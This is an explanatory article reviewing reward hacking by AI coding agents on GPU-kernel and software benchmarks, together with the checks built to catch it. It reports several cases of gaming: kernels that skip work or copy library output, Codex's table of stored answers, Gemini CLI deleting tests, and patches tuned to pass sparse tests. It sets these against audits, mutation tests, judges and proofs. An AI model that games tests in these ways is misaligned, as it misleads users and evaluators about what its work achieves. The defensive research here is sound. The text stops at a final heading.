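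Arledge documented the leaks in this task and the Kahan softmax task but published both tasks anyway. Arledge considered the leaks interesting examples of reward hacking and hoped others would fix them. A judge model caught only some of the bf16 kernels.

In a later funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, Arledge describes a suite of six tasks on three types of GPU; the original had seven tasks on one. The scoring still uses the hardware's limits. Every result must now pass an audit, assisted by a judge model, before it appears on the leaderboard, and Arledge reports disqualifying several impressive-looking results. The proposal doesn't name the missing task or mention a new rule for FP8, so the stricter review is the only clear change relevant to the leak. Inspecting the compiled kernel for the GPU's 8-bit multiplication instructions would be a direct fix.

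### Rules and searches in the source code

A benchmark that enforces a method must first state which operations a submission may use. Kevin's prompt forbids `torch.nn`, PyTorch's collection of network layers, except for a few parts that store and initialise weights. The checker gives zero reward to code that contains forbidden words. For these words, Baronio and colleagues list `torch.nn` and `torch.nn.functional`; `try` and `except`, which allow a fallback; and `pass`, which appeared in the submissions that inherited the reference's code.

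Such a list can easily be too broad. Applied literally, it would reject the kernel that the paper highlights, because that program stores its weights with `torch.nn.Parameter`. The actual check must therefore allow exceptions. A list can also be too narrow, since Python can multiply two matrices with the `@` operator. After the model used PyTorch for convolutions, Baronio and colleagues extended their ban to all of PyTorch's functional operators.

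Zang and colleagues analyse the program's structure instead, so the checker can recognise calls even when they are written differently. Their scan blocks calls to PyTorch's built-in operations and to external libraries. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a comparable layer of defence used in live kernel competitions.

GPT-5.5's ReLU program would pass any such search, because it makes no forbidden calls and contains a working kernel.

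### Checking what ran on the GPU

Liu and colleagues record which kernels start while each submission runs, and reject the submission if no Triton kernel runs. They run it in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because some submissions skipped their kernel in one of them. A similar check for CUDA would catch the ReLU program even if every test input were positive, because that program starts no kernel at the tested shape.

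During training with this check, the share of Level 2 submissions that Liu and colleagues classed as hacks fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. On Level 1, the share was 1.7 percent for their 14-billion-parameter model and about 10 percent for AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write Triton kernels. Without the check, training stopped improving the model after about 50 steps. The drop in hacks is limited evidence, because the model was trained against the same check that appears to have produced the count. It shows that fewer submissions ran without a kernel, but a kernel that merely copies PyTorch's result would still have counted as legitimate.

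Zang and colleagues go further by testing whether the kernel affects the answer. They run the submission normally, replace its kernel with one that does nothing, and run it again. If the output stays the same, the kernel wasn't needed. This exposes kernels that run but whose results the program ignores. It would probably miss the copying kernel from *TritonRL*, because the output stays blank without the copy. The second run also needs clean memory, or an answer left over from the first could make a useful kernel look unnecessary.

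On NVIDIA GPUs, Zang and colleagues also check the hardware's activity log for signs of a Triton kernel. Their checks together caught 13 submissions when each model had one attempt per task and 30 when it had five. Of those 30, 7 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had about 120 kernels accepted. One of the caught programs included a kernel that didn't contribute to the answer and called PyTorch's existing loss function instead. Another computed the individual terms of a Huber loss in Triton but left the sum or average to PyTorch.

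#### Measuring the kernel's share of the running time

A kernel can affect the answer and still do very little. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the submitted kernel only adds up channels and accounts for 0.014 percent of the GPU time. In a better solution, the model's kernels account for 86 percent. The researchers therefore add this share to the training reward:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in submitted kernels / total GPU time)

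This applies to correct submissions, and the speedup is capped at 3. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup will dominate because the share can't exceed 1, but many speedups are also close to 1. For example, PyTorch might take 9 milliseconds for a convolution and 1 millisecond for the steps after it.

| Submission | Total time | Speedup | Kernel share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps PyTorch's convolution and halves the other steps | 9.5 ms | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2.11 |
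| Replaces everything, with a convolution that takes 15 ms | 15.5 ms | 0.65 | 1.00 | 2.65 |

The slower program gets the higher reward. Liu and colleagues also discard training examples with a kernel share below 0.3, which would remove the faster program. With both measures, more kernels reached a speedup of 1.2 in their experiments, but kernel share seems safer as a diagnostic than as part of the score.

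### Review by a model or a person

Woo and colleagues combine a source-code check with a judge model, Qwen3-235B, that decides whether the submitted kernel does the core work. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once in ten attempts, first judged by output alone and then with the method check added.

| Model | Level 1, output only | Level 1, with method check | Level 2, output only | Level 2, with method check |
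|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| TritonRL, first version | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

Woo and colleagues attribute AutoTriton's losses to training without a strict enough check. The Level 1 results support this, since Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, loses only two points. But on Level 2, Qwen3-8B drops from 56 percent to zero, so specialised training can't be the whole explanation. Level 2 tasks have several operations, and a model can write a kernel for the easy ones and leave the rest to PyTorch. KernelBench's original prompt allowed this, which means part of the drop reflects a new rule.

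Results depend heavily on the exact rule. Liu and colleagues, who require only that some Triton kernel runs, found that 30.6 percent of AutoTriton's Level 2 submissions were correct and faster than PyTorch. Under Woo and colleagues' rule, the same model solved only 1 percent of those tasks. The studies used different GPUs and sampling methods, but those differences could hardly explain such a gap. Liu and colleagues criticise model judges as imprecise, with some reason, but their own check doesn't test whether the kernel did the main computation.

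Woo and colleagues report that their judge had false positive and false negative rates of 2 percent when they took Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts as correct. Two models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is limited evidence. The comparison with human experts covered only 22 kernels, and even one error in 22 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 20 percent.

The Stanford lab recommends that a person look carefully at any high-scoring output, even after all automatic checks. This review takes time. Arledge's proposal asks for $15,000 over six months, including $5,000 for the author's own time, most of which goes into auditing results.

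### When calling the library is the right answer

A ban on libraries can exclude good engineering, because calling a library is sometimes the best way to make a program fast. Zang and colleagues asked models to reproduce 50 cuBLAS routines in Triton. In every set-up that solved any of these tasks, the kernels ran on average at 0.42 to 0.80 times the speed of cuBLAS. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, solved 94 percent of the tasks, but its kernels took about twice as long as the library.

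The same applies to convolutions. The model Liu and colleagues trained used cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, for one convolution and wrote kernels for the steps around it. They note that cuDNN's convolutions are highly optimised and that their small models struggled to match them. This sensible solution would get no credit under a strict ban on PyTorch operations.

A benchmark meant to measure how well a model speeds up real programs should probably allow libraries and compare submissions with a well-configured reference. A bare library call then has a speedup of about 1 and needs no special rule. A ban on library calls is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure kernel writing, but the rules have to name the operations that the submitted kernel must perform, and a run-time check has to confirm that it performs them.

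The choice of tasks can also reduce the need for bans. Zang and colleagues include 110 standard PyTorch operations and 50 specialised operations from vLLM, a system for running language models. With five attempts per task, 29 of the 30 intercepted shortcuts were on the PyTorch tasks, where a ready-made function was easy to call. The vLLM tasks were harder to solve, but several agents beat the existing kernels on the ones they solved, with average speedups of up to 1.63×.

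## Stricter checks for kernels, from adversarial tests to proofs

Each repair described so far closes a gap that someone had already noticed. To find out how many wrong kernels still get through, several groups ran stricter tests on kernels that had passed a standard check. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstates models' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points, because its random tests leave out too many relevant inputs.

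Under their checklist, random tests should cover edge cases, number formats, memory layouts and ranges of values, and the inputs must affect the output. A ReLU test with only negative inputs breaks the last rule because the correct output is zero everywhere, so a program that returns zeros passes.

The 31 points include every kind of wrong kernel, so an accidental error at the edge of a matrix counts the same as skipping the computation on purpose. Most audits of accepted kernels have this limitation, which makes their failure rates weak evidence of how common shortcuts are.

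### Twelve gates for 2,638 accepted kernels

The largest audit is in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, by Shah and Shrestha. They took kernels from the public training data of *Dr. Kernel*, in which each example ends with a Triton kernel meant to replace a piece of PyTorch code. The data do not record whether a kernel was correct, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the kernel had been accepted. After removing failures caused by their own software setup, they had 2,638 kernels left. Their rebuilt version of KernelBench's original check accepted 93.7 percent of these.

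Their verifier applies twelve tests, called gates, each checking one property that a correct kernel should have. Two gates, for gradients and hardware limits, could not run on this collection. Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1 percent failed at least one of the other ten. The table lists six of the gates, and each percentage is based only on the kernels to which that gate applied.

| Property | Kernels that failed | Share |
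|---|---|---|
| Undefined and infinite values carry through to the output | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct on other values, including zeros, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Correct in 32-bit and both 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

Shah and Shrestha count 1,043 kernels (39.5 percent) as broken at any tolerance, mostly because of undefined and infinite values. Without the check for those values, 229 kernels (8.7 percent) remain: 126 gave varying outputs, 25 reused their output memory, 16 caused a GPU error and 62 did not run at all. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some of the 62 look like software incompatibilities. Leaving those out as well would lower the share to about 6.5 percent.

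The verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted, and accepted only 14 that KernelBench's check rejected. Nearly everything that fails KernelBench's check should also fail the verifier, because a kernel must pass every one of the verifier's gates and one of them already tests ordinary random inputs. Shah and Shrestha therefore seem wrong to argue that a merely stricter checker would disagree in both directions. Their manual review is better evidence that the verifier isn't merely stricter. Of the 31 disputed kernels they traced by hand, they judged 16 clearly broken, 8 dependent on the choice of tolerance and 7 outside the scope of the audit. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't carry over to all 1,487.

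### Which properties had the task asked for?

A calculation such as 0/0 produces an undefined value called NaN ("not a number"). Most operations return NaN when given NaN, including PyTorch's ReLU. A kernel that computes ReLU with CUDA's standard maximum function returns 0 instead, because that function ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number. This looks like an oversight rather than a shortcut, because the kernel does all the intended work on ordinary inputs and the difference gives it no advantage.

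How a kernel handles NaN can matter to a user. When Shah and Shrestha trained a model with their own kernels, they traced a NaN that appeared near step 250 to a faulty parameter. A kernel that turned NaN into 0 would have hidden the fault. They argue that a replacement for a PyTorch module must behave like the module, including on NaN inputs.

But a task in KernelBench's format comes with an input generator that normally produces only finite numbers, and Ouyang and colleagues describe this generator as fixing what the kernel has to handle. By that standard, the task does not require NaN to carry through. The gate would also reject GPT-5.5's cumulative-product kernel, which stops reading once the product reaches zero and is exact for all finite inputs. The property is worth adding to future tasks, but the 34.2 percent is not a rate of wrong answers on the inputs the original tasks describe.

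The same problem affects the gates for shape and number format. KernelBench deliberately fixes one shape, and many tasks use only 32-bit numbers. Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 accepted kernels from Sakana AI's collection, and all of them failed at least one gate because they support only 32-bit numbers. Without the precision gates, 43 (20.2 percent) still failed, 37 of them at a new shape. Only one gave wrong values on varied inputs at the original shape.

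A kernel that fails a repeatability check isn't necessarily wrong, because the last digits of a correct parallel sum can vary between runs. The 25 kernels that reuse their output memory are more clearly at fault. Such a kernel writes each result over the previous one, so a program that calls it twice and keeps both results ends up with two copies of the second. Shah and Shrestha report that one matrix multiplication kernel got its recorded speedup of 4.04 this way. A function's earlier results should stay intact even if the task doesn't say so, but a checker that compares each output immediately won't detect the fault.

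### Planting faults to test the checker

An audit can't easily measure how many wrong kernels a checker has accepted, because the true number is unknown. Mutation testing avoids this problem by planting the faults. The tester takes a working kernel, makes one small change that should break it, and repeats this many times. The share of broken versions that the checker rejects measures how well it catches faults. Du and colleagues used this method and found that KernelBench's check missed 16.9 percent of planted faults.

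*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses nine faults that Sarkar planted by hand. One is a faulty tail mask in softmax, which matters only when a row doesn't fill its block of memory. The faulty kernel fills the empty places with 0, whose exponential is 1, instead of −∞, whose exponential is 0. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each zero instead of 1/3.

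Sarkar tested the kernels by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, in this case with varied shapes. The correct answers came from a 64-bit calculation on the CPU, so rounding in the reference had little effect on the comparison. The faulty softmax failed on 13 of 30 random shapes, 6 of 10 shapes chosen from boundary values, and none of 10 regular shapes.

The study also reports that an ordinary fixed-shape check accepts all nine faulty kernels, which is hard to believe for some of them. GELU without its factor of one half returns about 1.68 for an input of 1, where the correct value is 0.84. KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of less than 0.02 there. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted eleven testing strategies to an extended version of Sarkar's collection, with ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. All eleven strategies,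 including a plain check with five random draws, caught all ten faults. The faults are therefore too easy to catch for the collection to show that one strategy is better than another.

Li and colleagues' own mutation study is much larger. They made 1,646 single changes to 90 accepted CUDA kernels, such as altering an arithmetic operation or an index, and tested the altered kernels on five random draws of inputs at a tolerance of 0.01. They then searched for inputs that would expose the faults those tests had missed.

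| Result | Planted changes |
|---|---|
| Unusable, mostly because the unaltered kernel failed its own test | 571 |
| Caught by the five draws | 539 |
| Missed by the five draws but exposed later | 77 |
| Shown to have no effect in this test set-up | 9 |
| Never exposed | 450 |

The five draws missed 77, or 12.5 percent, of the 616 faults known to change the output. The 450 unexposed changes make the true miss rate uncertain. Some may be harmless, such as replacing "x > 0" with "x ≥ 0" in ReLU, which returns 0 for an input of 0 either way. If all 450 were real faults, the miss rate would be 49 percent.

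Of the 77 faults exposed later, 69 needed deliberately structured inputs, such as unusual magnitudes or sign patterns. Only five appeared with additional random inputs, consistent with the earlier evidence that more draws from the same generator add little.

#### The same tests on published kernels

Li and colleagues then tested 838 published CUDA kernels. Five random draws, now at a tolerance of 0.0001, rejected 177 of them, and 32 draws rejected 179. Of the 548 kernels that passed the five draws, 136 (24.8 percent) failed a wider set of tests on 32-bit numbers.

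Another 362 kernels failed only when the inputs were in a 16-bit format. Adding the two groups gives a failure rate of 91 percent, but 359 of the 362 didn't run on 16-bit inputs at all, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that most of the publishers had promised they would. The 24.8 percent figure is a better measure of wrong results, although it includes differences in numerical convention.

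Another ReLU program among the 136 returns the right output but replaces the negative numbers in its input with zeros, so a user who needs the original data later no longer has it. Tests with only positive inputs miss this because there is nothing to overwrite. Overwriting inputs to save memory is common in PyTorch code and often deliberate, so the program could as easily be a careless optimisation as a shortcut.

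More demanding inputs can also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues' full set of tests flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels from Sarkar's collection, all on numbers near the limit of the 32-bit format. A version that chose tests based on each kernel's source code flagged two, and the five random draws flagged none. The records don't show whether the flagged differences would matter in practice.

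### Auditing the method as well as the output

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) pass a kernel only if its outputs are right, it performs the core computation itself where the rules require this, and its reported time covers all the work. To check whether a kernel does the computation itself, they find the PyTorch operations that do a large part of the submission's work and replace their results with random noise. If the final output changes, the submission depends on those operations. This should catch the *TritonRL* kernel that only copies PyTorch's result, because noise in the matrix multiplication's result would reach the copy.

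The audit covered 716 kernels, including 60 that the researchers chose because they call a library on purpose. It passed 172, failed 397 and reached no verdict on 147. Li and colleagues compared these results with the verdicts of six existing checkers. Excluding kernels without an audit verdict, 51.7 to 66.9 percent of the kernels a checker accepted had failed the audit, depending on the checker. The checkers also rejected 5.2 to 12.2 percent of the kernels that had passed.

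In the two main collections of AI-written CUDA kernels, 52 to 68 percent of the accepted kernels used forbidden libraries, while 4 to 10 percent produced wrong output. Li and colleagues applied the library ban themselves, as the original prompts contained no general ban. A model that called a library where the prompt allowed it had not taken a shortcut around the original task, even if the result is useless as evidence that the model can write kernels.

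Two people also reviewed 120 of the kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. They disagreed on 29, and a third person settled those. From this sample, Li and colleagues estimate that 44 to 52 percent of the accepted kernels in the two main collections are faulty, compared with 56 to 71 percent according to the audit. Part of the gap comes from the rules for judging a kernel. For example, one handwritten kernel spends 99.6 percent of its GPU time in NVIDIA's libraries and failed the audit, but the reviewers passed it because its description says that the matrix multiplications are unchanged.

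A strict audit also leaves many tasks without an accepted kernel. Li and colleagues used theirs to choose one kernel per task from a fixed pool. It found an acceptable kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks (27 percent), and at most two of those kernels were faulty. The six existing checkers chose kernels for 40 to 91 percent of the tasks, but 15 to 41 percent of their choices were faulty. Someone deploying kernels might settle for fewer of them for safety, but a benchmark that ignored the undecided tasks would give a distorted score.

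### From testing to proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a kernel, whereas even the widest set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them. The proof needs a formal statement of what the operation should compute and an argument that the kernel agrees with it, written so that a program called a verifier can check every step.

For a matrix multiplication, the formal statement is that every output element equals

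C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + A[i, 2] × B[2, j] + … + A[i, K] × B[K, j]

A simple kernel computes this with a loop that adds one product at a time. The argument is that after m steps, the running total equals the sum of the first m products. This holds at the start, when both are zero, and each step adds the same product to both, so after K steps the total is the required sum. If the loop stopped one step early, the verifier would reject the last part of the argument, whatever the matrices contained.

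Martínez and Sorensen did this for all 100 Level 1 tasks of KernelBench. They used Kuiper, a language for writing a kernel together with its proof. Kuiper translates the kernel into CUDA and also rules out reads outside an array and conflicts between threads. AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all the code. They first wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's tests, then the formal statement and the proof, using the verifier's error messages to correct their mistakes. One author guided the agents and reviewed the results.

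For simple operations such as ReLU, the formal statement fixes the output exactly. (The paper's text gives the number of such tasks as 14, but its appendix marks 22.) The verifier would reject a ReLU program that returns its input, without running any test, because an input of −1 must give 0. It would also reject a kernel that computes softmax correctly except when one particular number appears in the input, which tests would almost certainly miss.

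Other researchers start from finished CUDA code. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) adds about three minutes per kernel and proves memory and thread safety for 74 percent of the Level 1 kernels. It proves that a kernel computes the right function only for some elementwise operations, about 14 percent of the level according to Martínez and Sorensen. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues) instead formally checks whether two kernels are equivalent, for example before and after an optimisation. Kuiper probably covers more operations because the agent writes the kernel in a form suited to proof from the start.

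Early in this project too, several agents submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference or bypassed the verified kernel, so Martínez and Sorensen forbade this in writing. Proof languages also have commands that accept a step without proof. These are useful in unfinished work, but the researchers scan every finished kernel for them. Kuiper still lacks a few technical proofs.

### Proofs for candidates that had passed the tests

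Fast kernels often use hardware features that verifiers don't support. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, deal with this by combining tests and proofs in three steps:

1. They run the kernel repeatedly, delaying some threads at random, and reject it if the output ever changes.
2. An AI agent rewrites the kernel and the reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each rewritten program must give exactly the same bits as the original on every test.
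3. Agents translate both simple programs into Kuiper, test again for identical bits, and prove that both satisfy one formal statement. They derive this statement from the reference alone, so the kernel under test can't influence it.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimised kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks, retrying until each kernel passed KernelBench's tolerance tests. Fifteen gave the same bits as the reference and needed no proof. Two did nothing. Of the remaining 83, the researchers took 14 through all three steps and proved 11. Two of the other three used operations that Kuiper lacks.

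The two empty kernels were for ELU, which changes only negative numbers, and hardtanh, which only limits numbers to the range from −1 to 1. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues don't know why the model left the kernels empty, and present them as evidence against tolerance-based tests. But if these tasks draw their inputs between 0 and 1, as the ReLU task does, both functions return their input unchanged, and the tolerance is probably not why the kernels passed. They would be two more cases of the ReLU shortcut. Testing inputs such as −2 would have exposed both without any proof.

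To measure the first step separately, the researchers planted 143 faults in the way threads wait for one another. The test caught 92, and all but two of these showed up without any delays. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the output and three were in code that never ran. The other 20 involved threads in the same group of 32, and the method can't separate threads within a group.

The full process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, 112 of them for the formal statement and the proof. That is far too slow to use on every attempt in a training run, but reasonable for a kernel that a company will run for months. The method also works on heavily optimised code. The researchers validated three versions of a combined neural-network operation that run up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. In larger production kernels, the first step alone found two clear bugs.

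The proof applies to the simplified program, and only tests check that this program behaves like the original kernel. A kernel that misbehaves on one rare input could still pass if none of the tests included that input.

### Where proofs stop

#### Real numbers and rounding

For operations that involve sums, which are most of Level 1, Kuiper's proofs treat a kernel's numbers as exact real numbers. This removes the dispute over tolerances, because kernels that add the same terms in different orders compute the same real sum. But the proofs also set no limit on the rounding error. The textbook matrix-vector kernel that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 satisfies the same formal statement as the more accurate version that replaced it.

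GPT-5.5's group normalisation kernel failed the hidden tests because of rounding, but it should also pass such a proof, because its variance formula is correct for real numbers. The checker would therefore still need numerical tests to show whether the kernel's answers were accurate enough.

Proofs of this kind can also reject useful kernels. The third kernel that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues could not prove computes a sigmoid with a Taylor approximation, which replaces the exponential with a short sum of powers. The result may be accurate to every digit the user needs, but the sum does not equal the exponential, so no proof of equality exists. Deciding whether to accept the kernel requires an error tolerance.

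#### The formal statement

A proof can't rule out a faulty kernel if the statement it proves is incomplete or wrong. "Every row of the output sums to 1" is true of softmax, but also of a kernel that writes 1/n everywhere. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore require statements that fix the output completely as a function of the input, and they inspected each one by hand. Even a complete statement can be wrong. If the statement for the hinge loss had matched the targets to the rows instead of the columns, the verifier would have accepted Kimi K2.6's faulty kernel and rejected a correct one.

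Martínez and Sorensen point out that formal statements are short and reusable, so people can review them more easily than the kernels. The user also has to trust the verifier, the translation into CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the small pieces of unverified code that connect each kernel to PyTorch. Any of these may contain bugs, but they are the same for every kernel, so a bug has to be fixed only once.

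#### Speed

These proofs don't cover running time. Martínez and Sorensen put correctness first and say that their kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA. A benchmark would still have to time a kernel proven correct and choose a fair baseline for it.

#### Tasks that need no work

Proof does not prevent shortcuts when the task itself is trivial. The output of Level 2 problem 80 is always zero, so a kernel that writes zeros without reading its input would satisfy a correct formal specification, and a verifier would correctly accept it.

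In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues keep a list of such tasks and do not pass any kernel written for one. This rule stopped a submission for problem 80 that returned a stored zero. When a person reran it, a fresh copy of the program returned nothing, so the submission was wrong even though the answer to problem 80 is always zero.

Proof tools could be more useful here before any model attempts the task. A designer could try to prove that the reference always returns the same value, and remove or repair the task if the proof succeeds. For problem 23, the proof would fail for arbitrary weights but succeed if the designer assumed PyTorch's default scales and biases, which would show that the constant output depends on the weights.

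## Shortcuts past the tests of ordinary software benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks have no reference program to run beside the submission, only a fixed list of tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns True for leap years, and its tests check that 2000 and 2024 give True and 2023 gives False. This program passes:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

A program that returns True whenever 4 divides the year also passes. This common mistake ignores the rule that century years such as 1900 are leap years only if 400 divides them. Adding 1900 to the tests would catch this mistake but not the program above, which correctly returns False for 1900. Adding ten random years instead would catch the program above more than nine times in ten, because it is wrong for about one year in four. Those ten years would still miss the common mistake more than nine times in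 ten, because it affects only three years in 400.

EvalPlus (2023) showed early on that gaps in a benchmark's tests matter. When it added tests to existing sets of short Python problems, the models' scores fell.

Tests that check a property of the output, instead of comparing it with a listed answer, can also accept wrong solutions. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an old case involving GenProg, a system that evolves programs by trial and selection. GenProg had to sort a list, but the checker tested only whether the output was in order, so GenProg returned an empty list. The checker should also have tested whether the output contained the same elements as the input.

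### Faster patches for real codebases

*GSO* (2025) measures how well AI agents can speed up code in large software projects. Its 102 tasks come from 10 codebases, including NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. In each task, a human expert has already made some operation faster, and an agent has to write a patch (a set of code changes) that does the same. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup.

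Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, searched recent models' attempts for what they call reward hacks. Their detector labelled 30 percent of attempts as hacks on average. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18 percent of all attempts were hacks that passed, and for OpenAI's o3 it was 30 percent. Shetty and Jain count tampering with the test environment as a hack and don't give a separate figure for shortcuts.

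Under the 95 percent speed requirement, the hack rate fell to between 1 and 5 percent. In KernelBench, skipping work can bring an enormous speedup, so a speed requirement would do little to prevent it. GSO times each patch on varied workloads, and a trick that speeds up only a few of them probably falls short of the expert's overall gain. Penalising the remaining hacks still moved o3 from second place to sixth in the ranking.

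The detector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvements from gaming. GPT-5 reads this material K times independently, each time deciding whether the model's patch is a hack and giving reasons. The detector takes the majority verdict and uses the fraction of the K verdicts that agree with it as the confidence.

This confidence score measures GPT-5's consistency, not its accuracy, so a patch that misleads it in the same way on every reading gives a confidence of 1. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of detected hacks by hand while tuning the system, which helps against false alarms but can't reveal hacks the detector missed. They give no error rates.

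One example in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* comes from Hugging Face's Datasets library, where a user can select rows of a table by listing their positions. If the positions are consecutive, the library can take a single slice, which is about 100 times as fast as collecting the rows one by one. To detect this, the expert's patch compares every position with a counter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checks only the first, middle and last positions. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those are 0, 2 and 4, the same as in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7.

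The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists. The patch handles consecutive and reversed lists correctly, and it would mishandle a random list from a table of 1,000 rows at most about once in a million draws. More random tests would therefore be nearly useless, but a consecutive list with two positions swapped, such as 0, 3, 2, 1, 4, would expose the fault.

Another of Shetty and Jain's cases is more debatable. GPT-5 had to speed up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers. The format has only 65,536 possible values, so GPT-5's patch calculates all the exponentials once and looks them up in a table. Shetty and Jain object that the patch replaces a built-in function with a Python wrapper, speeds up only the default case and loses other features of the original. The loss of features is a real fault, but the table covers every 16-bit input, and lookup tables are a standard optimisation.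 They concede that what counts as reward hacking can be "surprisingly ambiguous".

### Features that work alone but not together

Building a whole program leaves more room for such gaps than writing a patch. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 whole-program tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each for a single feature. Hidden tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

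Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one database program, the agent wrote separate code for each operation. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Its grouping code, for instance, couldn't find columns that a join had added. The program violates its specification, which requires the features to work together, whereas the ReLU copy satisfied a literal reading of its task.

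The gap tends to grow with program size. According to the paper's main text, the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract gives 28). That adds up to about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Size is still a weak predictor for any single run, since the trend explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, although nearly all models did almost equally well on the visible tests.

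The clearest shortcut came from the C compiler task, in which the agent had to write a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a program that looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, so ranking the two by visible score puts the lookup table above the real compiler.

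Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from missed edge cases and from features that failed when combined. These failures are usually the result of incomplete work rather than attempts to fool the tests, so the name "reward hacking gap" is misleading for much of what it measures.

A compiler that nobody had tuned to SpecBench's visible tests also did worse on the hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests but 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that a compiler rejects invalid code, whereas the visible tests cover features of valid code. The hidden suite for this task therefore tests some new behavior as well as combinations of features that the agent could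 already test.

A small gap isn't necessarily a good result either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the hidden score has to be reported with the gap.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The database task's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement is about three tests. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several other tasks barely changed. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when the agent can do the work but lacked the signal. These results fit that conclusion, but one large improvement on so few tests is weak evidence for it.

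### Hidden tests compared with model judges

Gabor and colleagues reached a less favourable view of hidden tests. They gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, in a folder where the agent could read and edit the visible tests. For each problem they held back a random 30 percent of the original tests, up to a maximum of ten. They then compared three ways of detecting reward hacking:

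- **Held-out tests** flag a program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one.
- **File-edit detection** flags any change to the test files.
- **A model judge** reads the problem and the final program, and decides whether the program is a legitimate attempt.

The held-out tests flagged 14 programs across Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Seven were hacks and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case. On clearly stated problems, Claude Code also wrote three heuristics that passed every test, both visible and held-out.

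File-edit detection found one changed test script, in a run that still submitted a correct solution, and five deletions that Gemini CLI made after the tests had passed. It can't detect a program that hard-codes the expected answers. When GPT-5 judged the Codex and Claude Code submissions, it raised one false alarm on the clearly stated problems and missed no known hack. Gabor and colleagues therefore found that held-out tests added little to a good judge.

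The evidence for the judges is limited. The 308 submissions included only 12 hacks, and the paper's rates imply that about four of these were on clearly stated problems. A judge that misses a third of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in five. Human reviewers mainly checked programs that at least one method had flagged, so the count would probably omit any hack that every method missed.

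The choice of hidden tests probably explains much of the difference from *SpecBench*. A random sample of the original tests, like the random years in the leap-year example, catches memorised answers well, and no hard-coded solution to a clearly stated problem passed all the held-out tests. But if none of the original tests breaks a heuristic, no sample of them will either. Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote hidden tests that differ from the visible ones. The same pattern appears in kernels, where more inputs from the original generator exposed very little, but negated inputs caught the ReLU copy at once.

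Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier for a judge to review. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger codebases, and the two judges in the kernel audit agreed on only 6 of their 48 objections. A compiler of several thousand lines would be harder still to review, but hidden tests can show that it is wrong even when nobody can say why.

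### Tests that reject valid solutions

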